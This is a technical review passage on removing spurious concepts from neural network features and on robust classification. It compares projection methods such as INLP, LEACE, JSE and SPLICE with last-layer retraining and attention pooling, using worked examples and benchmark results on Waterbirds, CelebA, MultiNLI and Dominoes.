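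In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with a method called JSE. It estimates category and context directions in feature space together and keeps them orthogonal in the literal sense, at right angles to each other.

### Earlier removal methods

Most removal methods look for the context with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from frozen features. If a linear probe for the background has the weight vector $w$, the projection

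$$z' = \left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right) z$$

removes that direction from the features. One projection is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), therefore fits a new probe to the projected features, projects again, and continues until a linear probe can no longer find the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference between two groups' mean features hides a concept about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the remaining features less.

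*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduces RLACE, a method for removing a concept. It trains a linear predictor to recognise the concept while adjusting an orthogonal projection of fixed rank to make the predictor fail.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a formula. No linear probe can do better than a constant guess if the projected features have zero covariance with the concept labels. LEACE brings this covariance to zero while changing the features as little as possible on average. A nonlinear probe may still be able to predict the concept. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested extensions that also erase quadratic information and found that they could backfire, whereas LEACE was reliable.

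Zero covariance with the context labels is a linear relative of the unconditional independence that Funke and colleagues criticised, and it causes a similar problem. Take the ideal features $(a, b)$, with both birds and both backgrounds equally common and 90% of birds on their usual background. The correlation between $a$ and $b$ is then 0.8, and the covariance of the features with the background is the vector $(0.8, 1)$. After LEACE removes that direction, a linear head can only use multiples of

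$$a - 0.8\,b$$

This score is 0.2 for a waterbird on water and 1.8 for a waterbird on land. Noise therefore causes more errors on common pairings than on rare ones, as in Funke and colleagues' regression with independent codes.

### Why probes pick up the category

A probe trained to recognise the background may also use category features, even when the background is easy to recognise. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* under ideal conditions, in which separate features encode category and context, and the context features alone allow a probe to be right every time. They also assumed that the probe maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches this solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

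The probe will still use category features if these help with the examples nearest the boundary. For example, let $b$ be ±3 when the background is clear and ±1 when it is unclear, and suppose that every image with an unclear background shows the usual bird. A probe that reads only $b$ makes no mistakes and has a margin of 1. But the probe $(1, 1)$, which reads bird and background equally, also makes no mistakes, and its margin is 1.41. Projecting out this direction changes the features as follows:

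| Image | $(a, b)$ before | $(a, b)$ after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, clear water | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Waterbird, unclear water | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Waterbird, clear land | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

Before the projection, a classifier that used only $a$ was right on all three images. Now it labels the first bird a landbird and has no information for classifying the second, so removal has made a fair classifier depend on the background. The one remaining direction still predicts the background, so INLP would remove that as well and leave nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved that INLP can destroy all the information in a representation this way if it runs for enough rounds.

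Their experiments on text and synthetic data agreed with the theory. As category and concept became more correlated, INLP removed more of the category features, until the classifier did no better than chance. Adversarial removal, in which the network trains against a probe, by contrast left about as much of the concept in the features as ordinary training did on most datasets.

### The JSE algorithm

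JSE starts with two logistic regressions on the frozen features $z_i$, one for the category label $y_i$ and one for the context label $c_i$. It fits them together:

$$\min \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(w_{\mathrm{cat}}^\top z_i + b_{\mathrm{cat}},\, y_i\big) + \ell\big(w_{\mathrm{con}}^\top z_i + b_{\mathrm{con}},\, c_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{\mathrm{cat}}^\top w_{\mathrm{con}} = 0$$

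This turns DecAug's squared-cosine penalty into a strict requirement. Holstege and colleagues enforce it by subtracting from $w_{\mathrm{cat}}$ its component along $w_{\mathrm{con}}$ before computing the category prediction. They weight the two losses equally so that neither regression takes priority in determining the directions.

Category and context usually take up several directions each, and the first context vector may still contain some of the category. JSE therefore repeats the fit inside two nested loops:

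1. Fit the pair of regressions and rescale both weight vectors to length one.
2. Test whether the category vector is a genuine category direction. If it is, project it out of a working copy of the features and return to step 1.
3. When the test fails, the working copy should have little category information left. Take the context vector from the last fit and test whether it is a genuine context direction.
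4. If it is, add it to the list of context directions, project all the directions on that list out of the original features, and start again from step 1.
5. If it is not, stop.

With the context directions as the columns of a matrix $V_{\mathrm{con}}$, the final projection is

$$z' = \left(I - V_{\mathrm{con}} V_{\mathrm{con}}^\top\right) z$$

and a new linear head learns the category from $z'$. Using only the category directions instead gave similar results on Waterbirds, as did swapping the two loops.

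A direction $v$ has to pass two tests to count as a context direction. A logistic regression on the single number $v^\top z$ must predict the context better than a rule that ignores the image, and it must predict the context better than it predicts the category. The tests for a category direction are the same with the roles reversed. INLP already used the first test. JSE introduces the second to avoid removing a direction that mainly encodes the bird but also predicts the background.

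Both tests compare average losses. In the second test, let $d$ be the loss for predicting the context minus the loss for predicting the category. JSE averages $d$ within each of the four groups and gives the groups equal weight:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4} \bar d_g, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{4} s_g^2 / n_g}}$$

where $s_g^2$ is the variance of $d$ in group $g$ and $n_g$ is the number of images. (The published formula omits the square root, which the stated normal distribution requires.) A clearly negative $t$, at the 5% level, means that the direction encodes the context. Equal weights matter because a pure background direction also predicts the bird in 90% of images if 90% are on their usual background. Only the rare groups reveal the difference, and equal weighting gives them half of the total. On Waterbirds with a strong correlation, a simple average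 over all images gave worse results.

The second test can go wrong if one label is much easier to predict than the other, since even a good bird direction might then seem to encode the background. To correct for this, Holstege and colleagues compare $\bar d$ with an estimated difference in difficulty rather than with zero. When they made the context easier to predict in artificial data, the correction prevented a loss of accuracy at a correlation of 0.9.

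The tests also require examples of every pairing, so the published version of JSE can't run when one is withheld. If the training and validation sets contain no waterbirds on land, for example, one of the four group averages can't be computed.

### Results on artificial data, images and text

Holstege and colleagues first used artificial data with a known right answer. Each example had 20 normally distributed features. One determined the context label and another the category label, each with some noise, and the other 18 were irrelevant. With 2,000 examples and a correlation of 0.8 between the two relevant features, JSE found a single context direction close to the true one. INLP removed mixtures of the two features and left almost no category information.

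They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first. The context was whether the second sentence ended in two exclamation marks. In the hardest version of the main comparison, category and context matched in 90% of training examples, while in the test sets they were unrelated. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

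| | Artificial data, correlation 0.8 | Waterbirds, 90% | CelebA, 90% | MultiNLI, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.0 | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 48.6 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| RLACE | 55.9 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| LEACE | 54.0 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| JSE | 81.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

The figures are averages over 100 runs for the artificial data and five for the others. The settings were chosen using validation data with the same correlation as the training data, so the results don't depend on tuning with balanced examples, as many results on these datasets do.

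On Waterbirds, JSE beats the other removal methods by 16 points or more. All three of the earlier methods do worse than ERM there, and the accuracies for each group show why:

| Waterbirds group | ERM | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (common) | 98.4 | 61.1 | 91.9 |
| Waterbirds on water (common) | 92.0 | 78.6 | 88.8 |
| Landbirds on water (rare) | 77.5 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds on land (rare) | 72.9 | 95.4 | 89.6 |

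After LEACE, the common pairings are the hard ones, as the score $a - 0.8b$ predicts. For the artificial data, a rough calculation with the same score gives an average accuracy of about 73%, close to the reported 73.8%. Holstege and colleagues were surprised that information about the context feature remained in the artificial data after LEACE, even though no linear classifier could predict the context label. The score explains this too, since one would expect that result if the surviving feature is a mixture of $a$ and $b$.

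JSE brings the four groups within about three points of one another. This is good evidence that JSE's advantage on Waterbirds comes from a better choice of direction, because the methods share the same backbones and all end with a new linear head.

The text results are less favourable to JSE. At 90%, LEACE's worst-group accuracy is four points above JSE's, and the two have almost the same average accuracy. RLACE is two points behind JSE. LEACE does best on the rare pairings. JSE does best on the common ones, as ERM does, so it has probably left some of the context in place. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the two concepts overlap in its features.

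JSE did outperform the other methods in another experiment on the same text. The researchers trained BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so that it would not learn to rely on them, and then applied each method to its features. Only JSE left accuracy unchanged. The other methods removed more of the category features as the correlation in the data used for removal increased, which is the damage Kumar and colleagues had described.

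### Stronger correlations and simple reweighting

JSE depends on the rare pairings to tell category from context, so it weakens when they become very rare. Holstege and colleagues also compared it with two methods that don't split the features: group DRO and group-weighted ERM, which samples all four groups equally often. Each method trained only the last layer, on the same fine-tuned backbones. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

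| | Waterbirds, 90% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 90% | CelebA, 95% | MultiNLI, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 83.3 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 63.4 |
| Group-weighted ERM | 87.6 | 86.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | 85.9 | 85.1 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 64.0 |

When the correlation rises from 90% to 95% on Waterbirds, JSE loses 4.5 points and group-weighted ERM loses 1.2. Holstege and colleagues attribute JSE's drop to estimation noise. With few rare examples, two orthogonal vectors can fit the training data well without lying close to the true directions. In the artificial data, JSE also got worse when the sample was small and the correlation high. INLP got worse with larger samples, apparently because more data made it easier to detect that category features predict the context.

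The researchers describe JSE as comparable to reweighting or better except at 95%. That seems generous, since group-weighted ERM is ahead by 3.6 points on CelebA and 5.3 on MultiNLI at 90%. For robustness alone, then, separating the features adds little beyond sampling the groups equally. JSE may be more useful when context labels are scarce, because it needs them only to find the context directions and can then train the head on every image. With context labels for 500 images, it did slightly better on average than group-weighted ERM on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The researchers also say their main aim is interpretability, not accuracy.

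JSE can remove several contexts in turn, but the removals may interfere with each other. On CelebA, removing gender and then glasses gave a worst-group accuracy with respect to glasses of 69.0%, compared with 74.2% after removing glasses alone and 64.0% for ERM. The test set had only 30 blond people with glasses, so the difference between 69.0% and 74.2% is uncertain.

### When the correct directions are not orthogonal

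JSE assumes that the category directions in feature space are at right angles to the context directions. It also assumes that the trained network has features for both, for which there is some independent evidence. The first assumption can fail even in a very simple network. Suppose that $s_1$ is the category, $s_2$ is the context, and the features are

$$x_1 = s_1 + 0.5\,s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2$$

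The weights $(1, -0.5)$ recover the category exactly, because $x_1 - 0.5x_2 = s_1$, and the weights $(0, 1)$ recover the context. The cosine between them is

$$\frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx -0.45$$

which is an angle of about 117 degrees. No orthogonal pair can therefore be correct for both. If the context vector is $(0, 1)$, the category vector has to be $(1, 0)$, and its score $s_1 + 0.5s_2$ changes with the background.

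An orthogonal fit leaves some context in the category score. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the fit uses least squares instead of logistic regression, the best orthogonal pair gives a score proportional to $s_1 + 0.19s_2$, so most of the context is gone.

Yet an orthogonal projection could remove it completely. Changing the context moves the features in the direction $(0.5, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the correct category weights $(1, -0.5)$, so projecting out that direction leaves exactly $s_1$. But $(0.5, 1)$ is a poor probe for the context because its score also depends on $s_1$, and JSE chooses its vectors partly by how well they predict the context.

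Holstege and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the full category and context subspaces need not be orthogonal, as long as each contains an informative part that is orthogonal to the other. High-dimensional features should have enough room for this. For example, if the network also had a third feature $x_3 = s_1 - 0.5s_2$, then $x_1 + x_3 = 2s_1$. The category weights $(1, 0, 1)$ and the context weights $(0, 1, 0)$ would then be both correct and orthogonal.

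This is a reasonable reply for the 300 dimensions kept from each image network, but extra dimensions don't guarantee that a network's features will cancel out in this way. The good results on Waterbirds suggest that JSE found useful orthogonal directions there, while the results on MultiNLI suggest that it sometimes can't find them.

They also tested a violation directly by setting the angle between the true category and context weights to 75 degrees in the artificial data. JSE found two orthogonal vectors close to the true ones, removed a small part of the category and left a small part of the context. Its accuracy fell slightly but stayed above that of the other removal methods, which lost some category information even when the two features were uncorrelated. The result is encouraging, but the test used only one angle, and 75 degrees is a mild violation (cosine 0.26).

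The orthogonality assumption remains common. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes concept vectors orthogonal before removing one of them, and finds that this lowers accuracy on clean images less than using the original vectors, though the original vectors did slightly better on images with the unwanted concept added. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) builds its theory on orthogonal subspaces for stable and spurious features. It notes that even when the subspaces are orthogonal, some spurious directions may hardly vary between the training environments, so they can't be identified from the data.

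### Preserving the category while hiding the context

A year after JSE, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) returned to LEACE's stricter goal that no linear probe should find the concept. JSE had dropped this goal. Even a perfect removal by JSE leaves the bird feature $a$ intact, so a probe can still use it to guess the background. That is harmless for a bird classifier, but it may be unacceptable if the concept is gender and the aim is to hide it.

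The new method, SPLICE, adds a second condition to LEACE. For a projection $P$, features $x$, concept $c$ and task label $y$, it requires

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, c) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$$

The method uses the projection that changes the features least while meeting both conditions. This projection is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points along the removed direction onto a subspace that need not be perpendicular to that direction.

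The second condition sounds as if it would prevent the damage that LEACE does, but Holstege and colleagues also proved that its effect disappears in one important case. All projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if one then trains a new linear head without regularisation. The Waterbirds example shows the reason. With a correlation of 0.8, the two methods turn the features $(a, b)$ into

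$$\text{LEACE:}\;\; (a - 0.8b)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{SPLICE:}\;\; \frac{a - 0.8b}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both outputs depend only on $a - 0.8b$, so SPLICE has not recovered the pure bird feature. But its output is about 3.6 times longer, so a head trained with a penalty on large weights can use it more easily.

The experiments support this. In one that used short biographies, with "professor" as the category and gender as the concept to remove, SPLICE had higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the two were strongly correlated and the new head used regularisation. The difference disappeared as the regularisation became weak. The choice of projection also matters when the last layer is not retrained, as is usual with language models. In Llama 2 7B, both methods largely removed the influence of occupational stereotypes on the choice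 between "he" and "she". LEACE reduced the influence of factual gender, as in "waitress", from an odds ratio of 15.7 to 12.1, while SPLICE raised it to 24.3. Both changes are distortions, though the increase may be preferable. The paper does not compare either method with JSE.

*Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026) uses no context labels. It trains an orthogonal projection inside a network that detects manipulated faces, using only the classification loss. The paper argues that this loss will stop the projection from removing real evidence of forgery. But when a shortcut also predicts the label in the training data, the same loss should discourage removal of the shortcut, so this argument cannot by itself explain any improvement.

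### Projections in vision-language models

CLIP and similar models place images and texts in a shared feature space, so they can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". One can also find a context direction this way, using the text features of a description of the context instead of fitting a probe to correlated images.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) collects the features of such descriptions as the columns of a matrix $A$ and projects them out of the text features of the category names:

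$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

In its experiments, this plain projection failed to improve performance, possibly because a few phrases describe a context only roughly. The paper therefore calibrates the projection with pairs of phrases that should mean the same once the context is removed, such as descriptions of one category in two contexts. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) asks a language model which concepts are likely to help or harm a task. It then removes the directions for harmful concepts and strengthens those for helpful ones, but warns that these directions also contain other concepts. Text descriptions avoid the need for the labelled dataset that a probe requires, but they may not isolate the intended concept.

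Other methods look for the context in the image features. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) decomposes these features into 50 concepts and removes the ones that match descriptions of the background. It reports a 22.6% improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) separates an object component from the rest of the representation, without retraining or group labels, and also improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. These gains are weak evidence of how the methods handle withheld combinations, because the models had trained on huge collections of captioned images, which probably included waterbirds on land.

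INLP is also still in use. *IndicFairFace* (2026) applies it to CLIP to reduce geographical bias in the representation of Indian faces, but combines it with interpolation to limit the change. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) similarly treats full orthogonal projection as an extreme case of a more general method.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) measures how far context displaces images in frozen features. Images whose background conflicted with their category lay on average 47% of the way towards the opposite category, and the paper's projection reduced this to 11%. This suggests that the projection removed most of the displacement, although the measurement uses only two of 768 dimensions.

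## Retraining the last layer, and what pooling mixes together

Keeping a trained network's features and replacing only the head is simpler than concept removal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this can match methods that train the whole network for robustness. This suggests that ordinary training may already produce category features that a suitable head can pick out, so a network may not need a built-in split between category and context features.

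### Deep feature reweighting

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has two stages:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the usual training set, spurious correlation included.
2. Freeze the backbone, discard the head, and fit a new linear head on a small balanced set, in which every group is equally common.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation images. On Waterbirds, this left about 500 images for fitting weights on 2,048 features, so the head could easily have overfit to accidental patterns. To prevent this, they averaged ten heads fitted to different random selections and used a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

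With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the accuracies in per cent were:

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

In 2022 these scores matched the best published ones. DFR also needs group labels only for the balanced set, while group DRO needs them for every training image. But DFR trains its last layer on validation images that group DRO uses only for tuning.

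The balance of the second set matters more than the two-stage procedure. *NeuronTune* (2025) shows why in a linear model. If the context agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the retraining images, the weight that the new head puts on the context features is proportional to

$$2p - 1$$

This factor is 0.9 at Waterbirds' 95% correlation and zero at 50%. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both sets and found the same pattern in real networks. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the second set was more balanced than the first.

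It also helps if the backbone has not trained on the balanced images. When Kirichenko and colleagues took them from the CelebA training set instead, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, nearly eight points lower. A backbone may produce different features for images it has already fitted than for new ones.

### What ordinary training leaves in the features

DFR can only work if the frozen features contain the category in usable form. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on the same birds with and without a landscape. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

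| Training images on the usual background | Test birds on landscapes | Test birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The networks recognise the birds about equally well when the background is removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to process bird and background largely independently and add the results in the last layer, where a new head can change their relative weights.

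In the last row, the backbone was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. In a related experiment, a model trained by ERM without the rare groups had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Fitting a new head to balanced images raised these to 89.9% and 89.0%. This is good evidence that a backbone can learn category features that still work in combinations absent from its training data. But the new head was trained on those combinations, so the experiment does not test a classifier whose backbone and head were both trained without them.

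Much of the knowledge about birds also came from ImageNet. Starting from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9% on the small Waterbirds dataset, but still reached 85.0% on the much larger CelebA.

The Dominoes dataset provides a test without pretraining. Each image is two pictures, one above the other. In the version from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), one picture is a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other is a photograph of a car or truck. Each predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly. Several standard networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomising the photograph had no effect on their outputs, even though one of the architectures could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

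Kirichenko and colleagues used the lower picture as the category and the upper digit as the context. When the two agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, a last layer fitted to balanced images predicted the category almost as well as a network trained on the lower pictures alone. When the two always agreed, this still worked if the lower pictures were digits or clothes, but not if they were photographs. For photographs, the features were about as useful as those of a network trained only on the upper digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy. Ordinary training can therefore fail to learn the category when a much simpler context always predicts it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same dataset, networks do respond to the photographs if one treats the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features.

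### The backbone matters more than the robustness method

If ERM already learns good category features, methods such as group DRO may improve only the head. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 68.8% before DFR and 91.1% after it, while group DRO's was 90.6% before and 90.0% after. On six image and text datasets, no robustness method they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points after DFR.

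The choice of backbone made a larger difference. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ERM and a new head. It still reached 94% on Waterbirds when the backbone had no training on that dataset. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird, and Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main test of feature learning.

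Their comparison did not include methods that split the representation, so it doesn't rule out that a split could improve the features. It does suggest a better test, in which the split network and an ERM network with the same backbone both get new heads fitted to the same balanced images. DecAug and the method of Funke and colleagues both predate DFR, and their papers do not include this test.

### Signs that some features remain mixed

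A linear head can only reweight the features it receives. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined individual features in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch when there was one. DFR gave some of these mixed features substantial weight.

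The example images are few, but the accuracies also suggest that the new head still uses the patch:

| Group | ERM, per cent | DFR, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

After DFR, a patch makes both kinds of lesion easier to classify. No malignant images with patches existed, so Le and colleagues pasted patches into some malignant images for the validation and test sets. The head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. If so, the 98.6% is weak evidence of how well it classifies lesions.

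Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, propose a different reason why a new head may not be enough, which is that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They select features from all layers and fit the classifier to those, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### The core effect percentage

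Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace the mixing to global average pooling. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer outputs a set of channels, each a small grid with one value for each location in the image. Most such networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each grid with its mean, so the head receives only these means.

To measure the mixing, Chew and Wang exchange one part of an image at a time. Let $f(s, c)$ be the network's output for an image with category part $s$ and context part $c$, and let $s'$ and $c'$ be the corresponding parts of other images. The effects of the two exchanges are

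$$E_{\mathrm{cat}} = \|f(s, c) - f(s', c)\|_1, \qquad E_{\mathrm{con}} = \|f(s, c) - f(s, c')\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes. The core effect percentage (CEP) is the average share of the category part:

$$\mathrm{CEP} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_{\mathrm{cat}}}{E_{\mathrm{cat}} + E_{\mathrm{con}}}\right] \times 100\%$$

The CEP is near 100% if only the category matters and near 0% if only the context does. It differs from accuracy. For example, suppose a network's score is $3a + b$, with $a = \pm 1$ for the category and $b = \pm 1$ for the context. Switching the category changes the score by 6 and switching the context changes it by 2, so the CEP is 75%, but the network makes no mistakes because the sign of the score always matches the category.

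Chew and Wang measured CEP on a ten-class version of Dominoes, with handwritten digits as the context and ten kinds of photographed object as the category. Each object has a usual digit, which accompanies it in 95% of the 43,960 training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, then retrained different parts of it on 1,000 balanced images. The CEPs of the final predictions were:

| Network | CEP, per cent |
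|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9 |
| New last layer (DFR) | 81.6 |
| New last layer plus an extra fully connected layer | 83.0 |
| New last layer and last convolutional layer | 85.7 |
| Attention pooling and new last layer | 95.2 |
| ERM on data without the correlation | 95.6 |

Retraining the last layer removes less than half of the gap between ERM and the network trained without the correlation. Replacing average pooling with attention pooling removes nearly all of it. When Chew and Wang trained the attention module to predict the digit instead of the object, the CEP fell to 6.1%, so the same frozen backbone can support either task.

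These figures measure how much the predictions depend on the digit. They alone are not evidence of mixing, because the score $3a + b$ could come from two separate features. The evidence for mixing comes from applying CEP inside the ERM network. CEP was often around 50% for whole channels, but mostly close to 0% or 100% for single locations within a channel. The same channel therefore responds to the digit in one place and to the object in another.

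### How averaging mixes category and context

A network with two channels and two locations is enough to show the problem. One location covers the photograph and the other covers the digit, and the channel values are:

| Content | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 3 |
| Digit 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Digit 1 | 0 | 2 |

Cars usually appear with a 0 and trucks with a 1. Averaging over the two locations gives:

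| Image | Photograph | Digit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with 0 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Car with 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Truck with 0 | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Truck with 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) |

The two unusual images have identical averages, so no head can distinguish them, however many balanced images it trains on. Before averaging, the photograph's values differ clearly between the two images.

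Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) replaces the fixed average with a weighted one. If $A_{j,l}$ is the value of channel $j$ at location $l$, and there are $N$ locations, the two kinds of pooling are

$$h_j = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\, A_{j,l} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_j = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{j,l}\, A_{j,l}$$

The weights $\alpha_{j,l}$ depend on the image. In the simplest form of attention, a learned query vector is multiplied with the channel values at each location, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the example, the query $(2, 2)$ gives every photograph a score of 8 and every digit a score of 4. The softmax weights are then

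$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + e^4} \approx 0.982 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^4}{e^8 + e^4} \approx 0.018$$

The car with a 1 now becomes about (2.95, 1.02), and the truck with a 0 becomes about (1.02, 2.95). A head that subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 gives these two images scores of 1.93 and −1.93, and gives the two usual images scores of 2 and −2.

The actual module uses several queries, two layers of attention, and multiple attention heads that can focus on different regions. Chew and Wang don't explicitly encode position, so the module has to recognise relevant content rather than learn to attend to one half of the image. The backbone stays frozen while the module and the new classification head train on the balanced images.

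Averaging does not always lose the category, however. Suppose that the digit 0 produces $(2, 2)$ and the digit 1 produces $(0, 0)$, with the photographs as before:

| Image | Average | Channel 1 minus channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car with 0 | (2.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| Car with 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Truck with 0 | (1.5, 2.5) | −1 |
| Truck with 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 |

If each exchange switches to the other object or the other digit, both averaged channels have a CEP of 50%, as in the first case. But a linear head can now recover the category perfectly, because the digit's effects on the two channels cancel.

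*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) gives an identity that explains the difference. With a linear head, the score of an image equals the average of the scores the head would give at each location. The digit therefore leaves the score unchanged only if the head's weights $w$ are perpendicular to the change the digit makes in the channel values. In the second case this change is $(2, 2)$, and the weights $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular to it. In the first case it is $(2, -2)$, the same as the change from truck to car, so any head whose score is unaffected by the digit also cannot distinguish a truck from a car.

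Chew and Wang argue that a new head must either keep a mixed feature, along with its context, or lose the category information in it. The second example shows that a head can also combine two mixed features so that their context cancels. With 512 channels there should be many ways to do this, but it is difficult to find the right weights from 1,000 images. The new head's CEP of 81.6% shows that it did not find them, but not whether averaging had destroyed the information or only made it hard to recover. Repeating the experiment with a much larger balanced set would help distinguish these two explanations.

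### Results on six benchmarks

Chew and Wang compared DAR with eight other methods on six datasets. Besides Dominoes, Waterbirds and CelebA, they used Spawrious (AI-generated dogs of four breeds in different landscapes), Spuco-Animals (birds on land or water, and dogs indoors or outdoors) and UrbanCars (city and country cars, with both the background and a second object as context). The table shows accuracy on the test images that break the correlation, in per cent:

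| | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DAR beats DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The smallest leads, on CelebA and Waterbirds, are not much larger than the variation between the three runs. Group DRO beats DAR on Waterbirds and is practically level with it on Dominoes. On Spawrious, simply discarding images until the groups are equal in size gives 98.8%.

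These scores are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. Chew and Wang used a smaller network without pretraining, a larger Waterbirds training set with equal numbers of both kinds of bird, and an average over all the unusual pairings instead of the worst group. They report that DAR also outperformed DFR with a ResNet-50, with pretrained weights, and with a 90% correlation.

On Dominoes, DAR relies on the digit only slightly more than a network trained without the correlation does, but it still misclassifies 21% of the unusual images. Most of these errors probably come from weak category features. Consistent with this, training the backbone with spectral decoupling, a loss meant to encourage a network to learn more than the easiest features, improved both DFR and DAR on Spuco-Animals.

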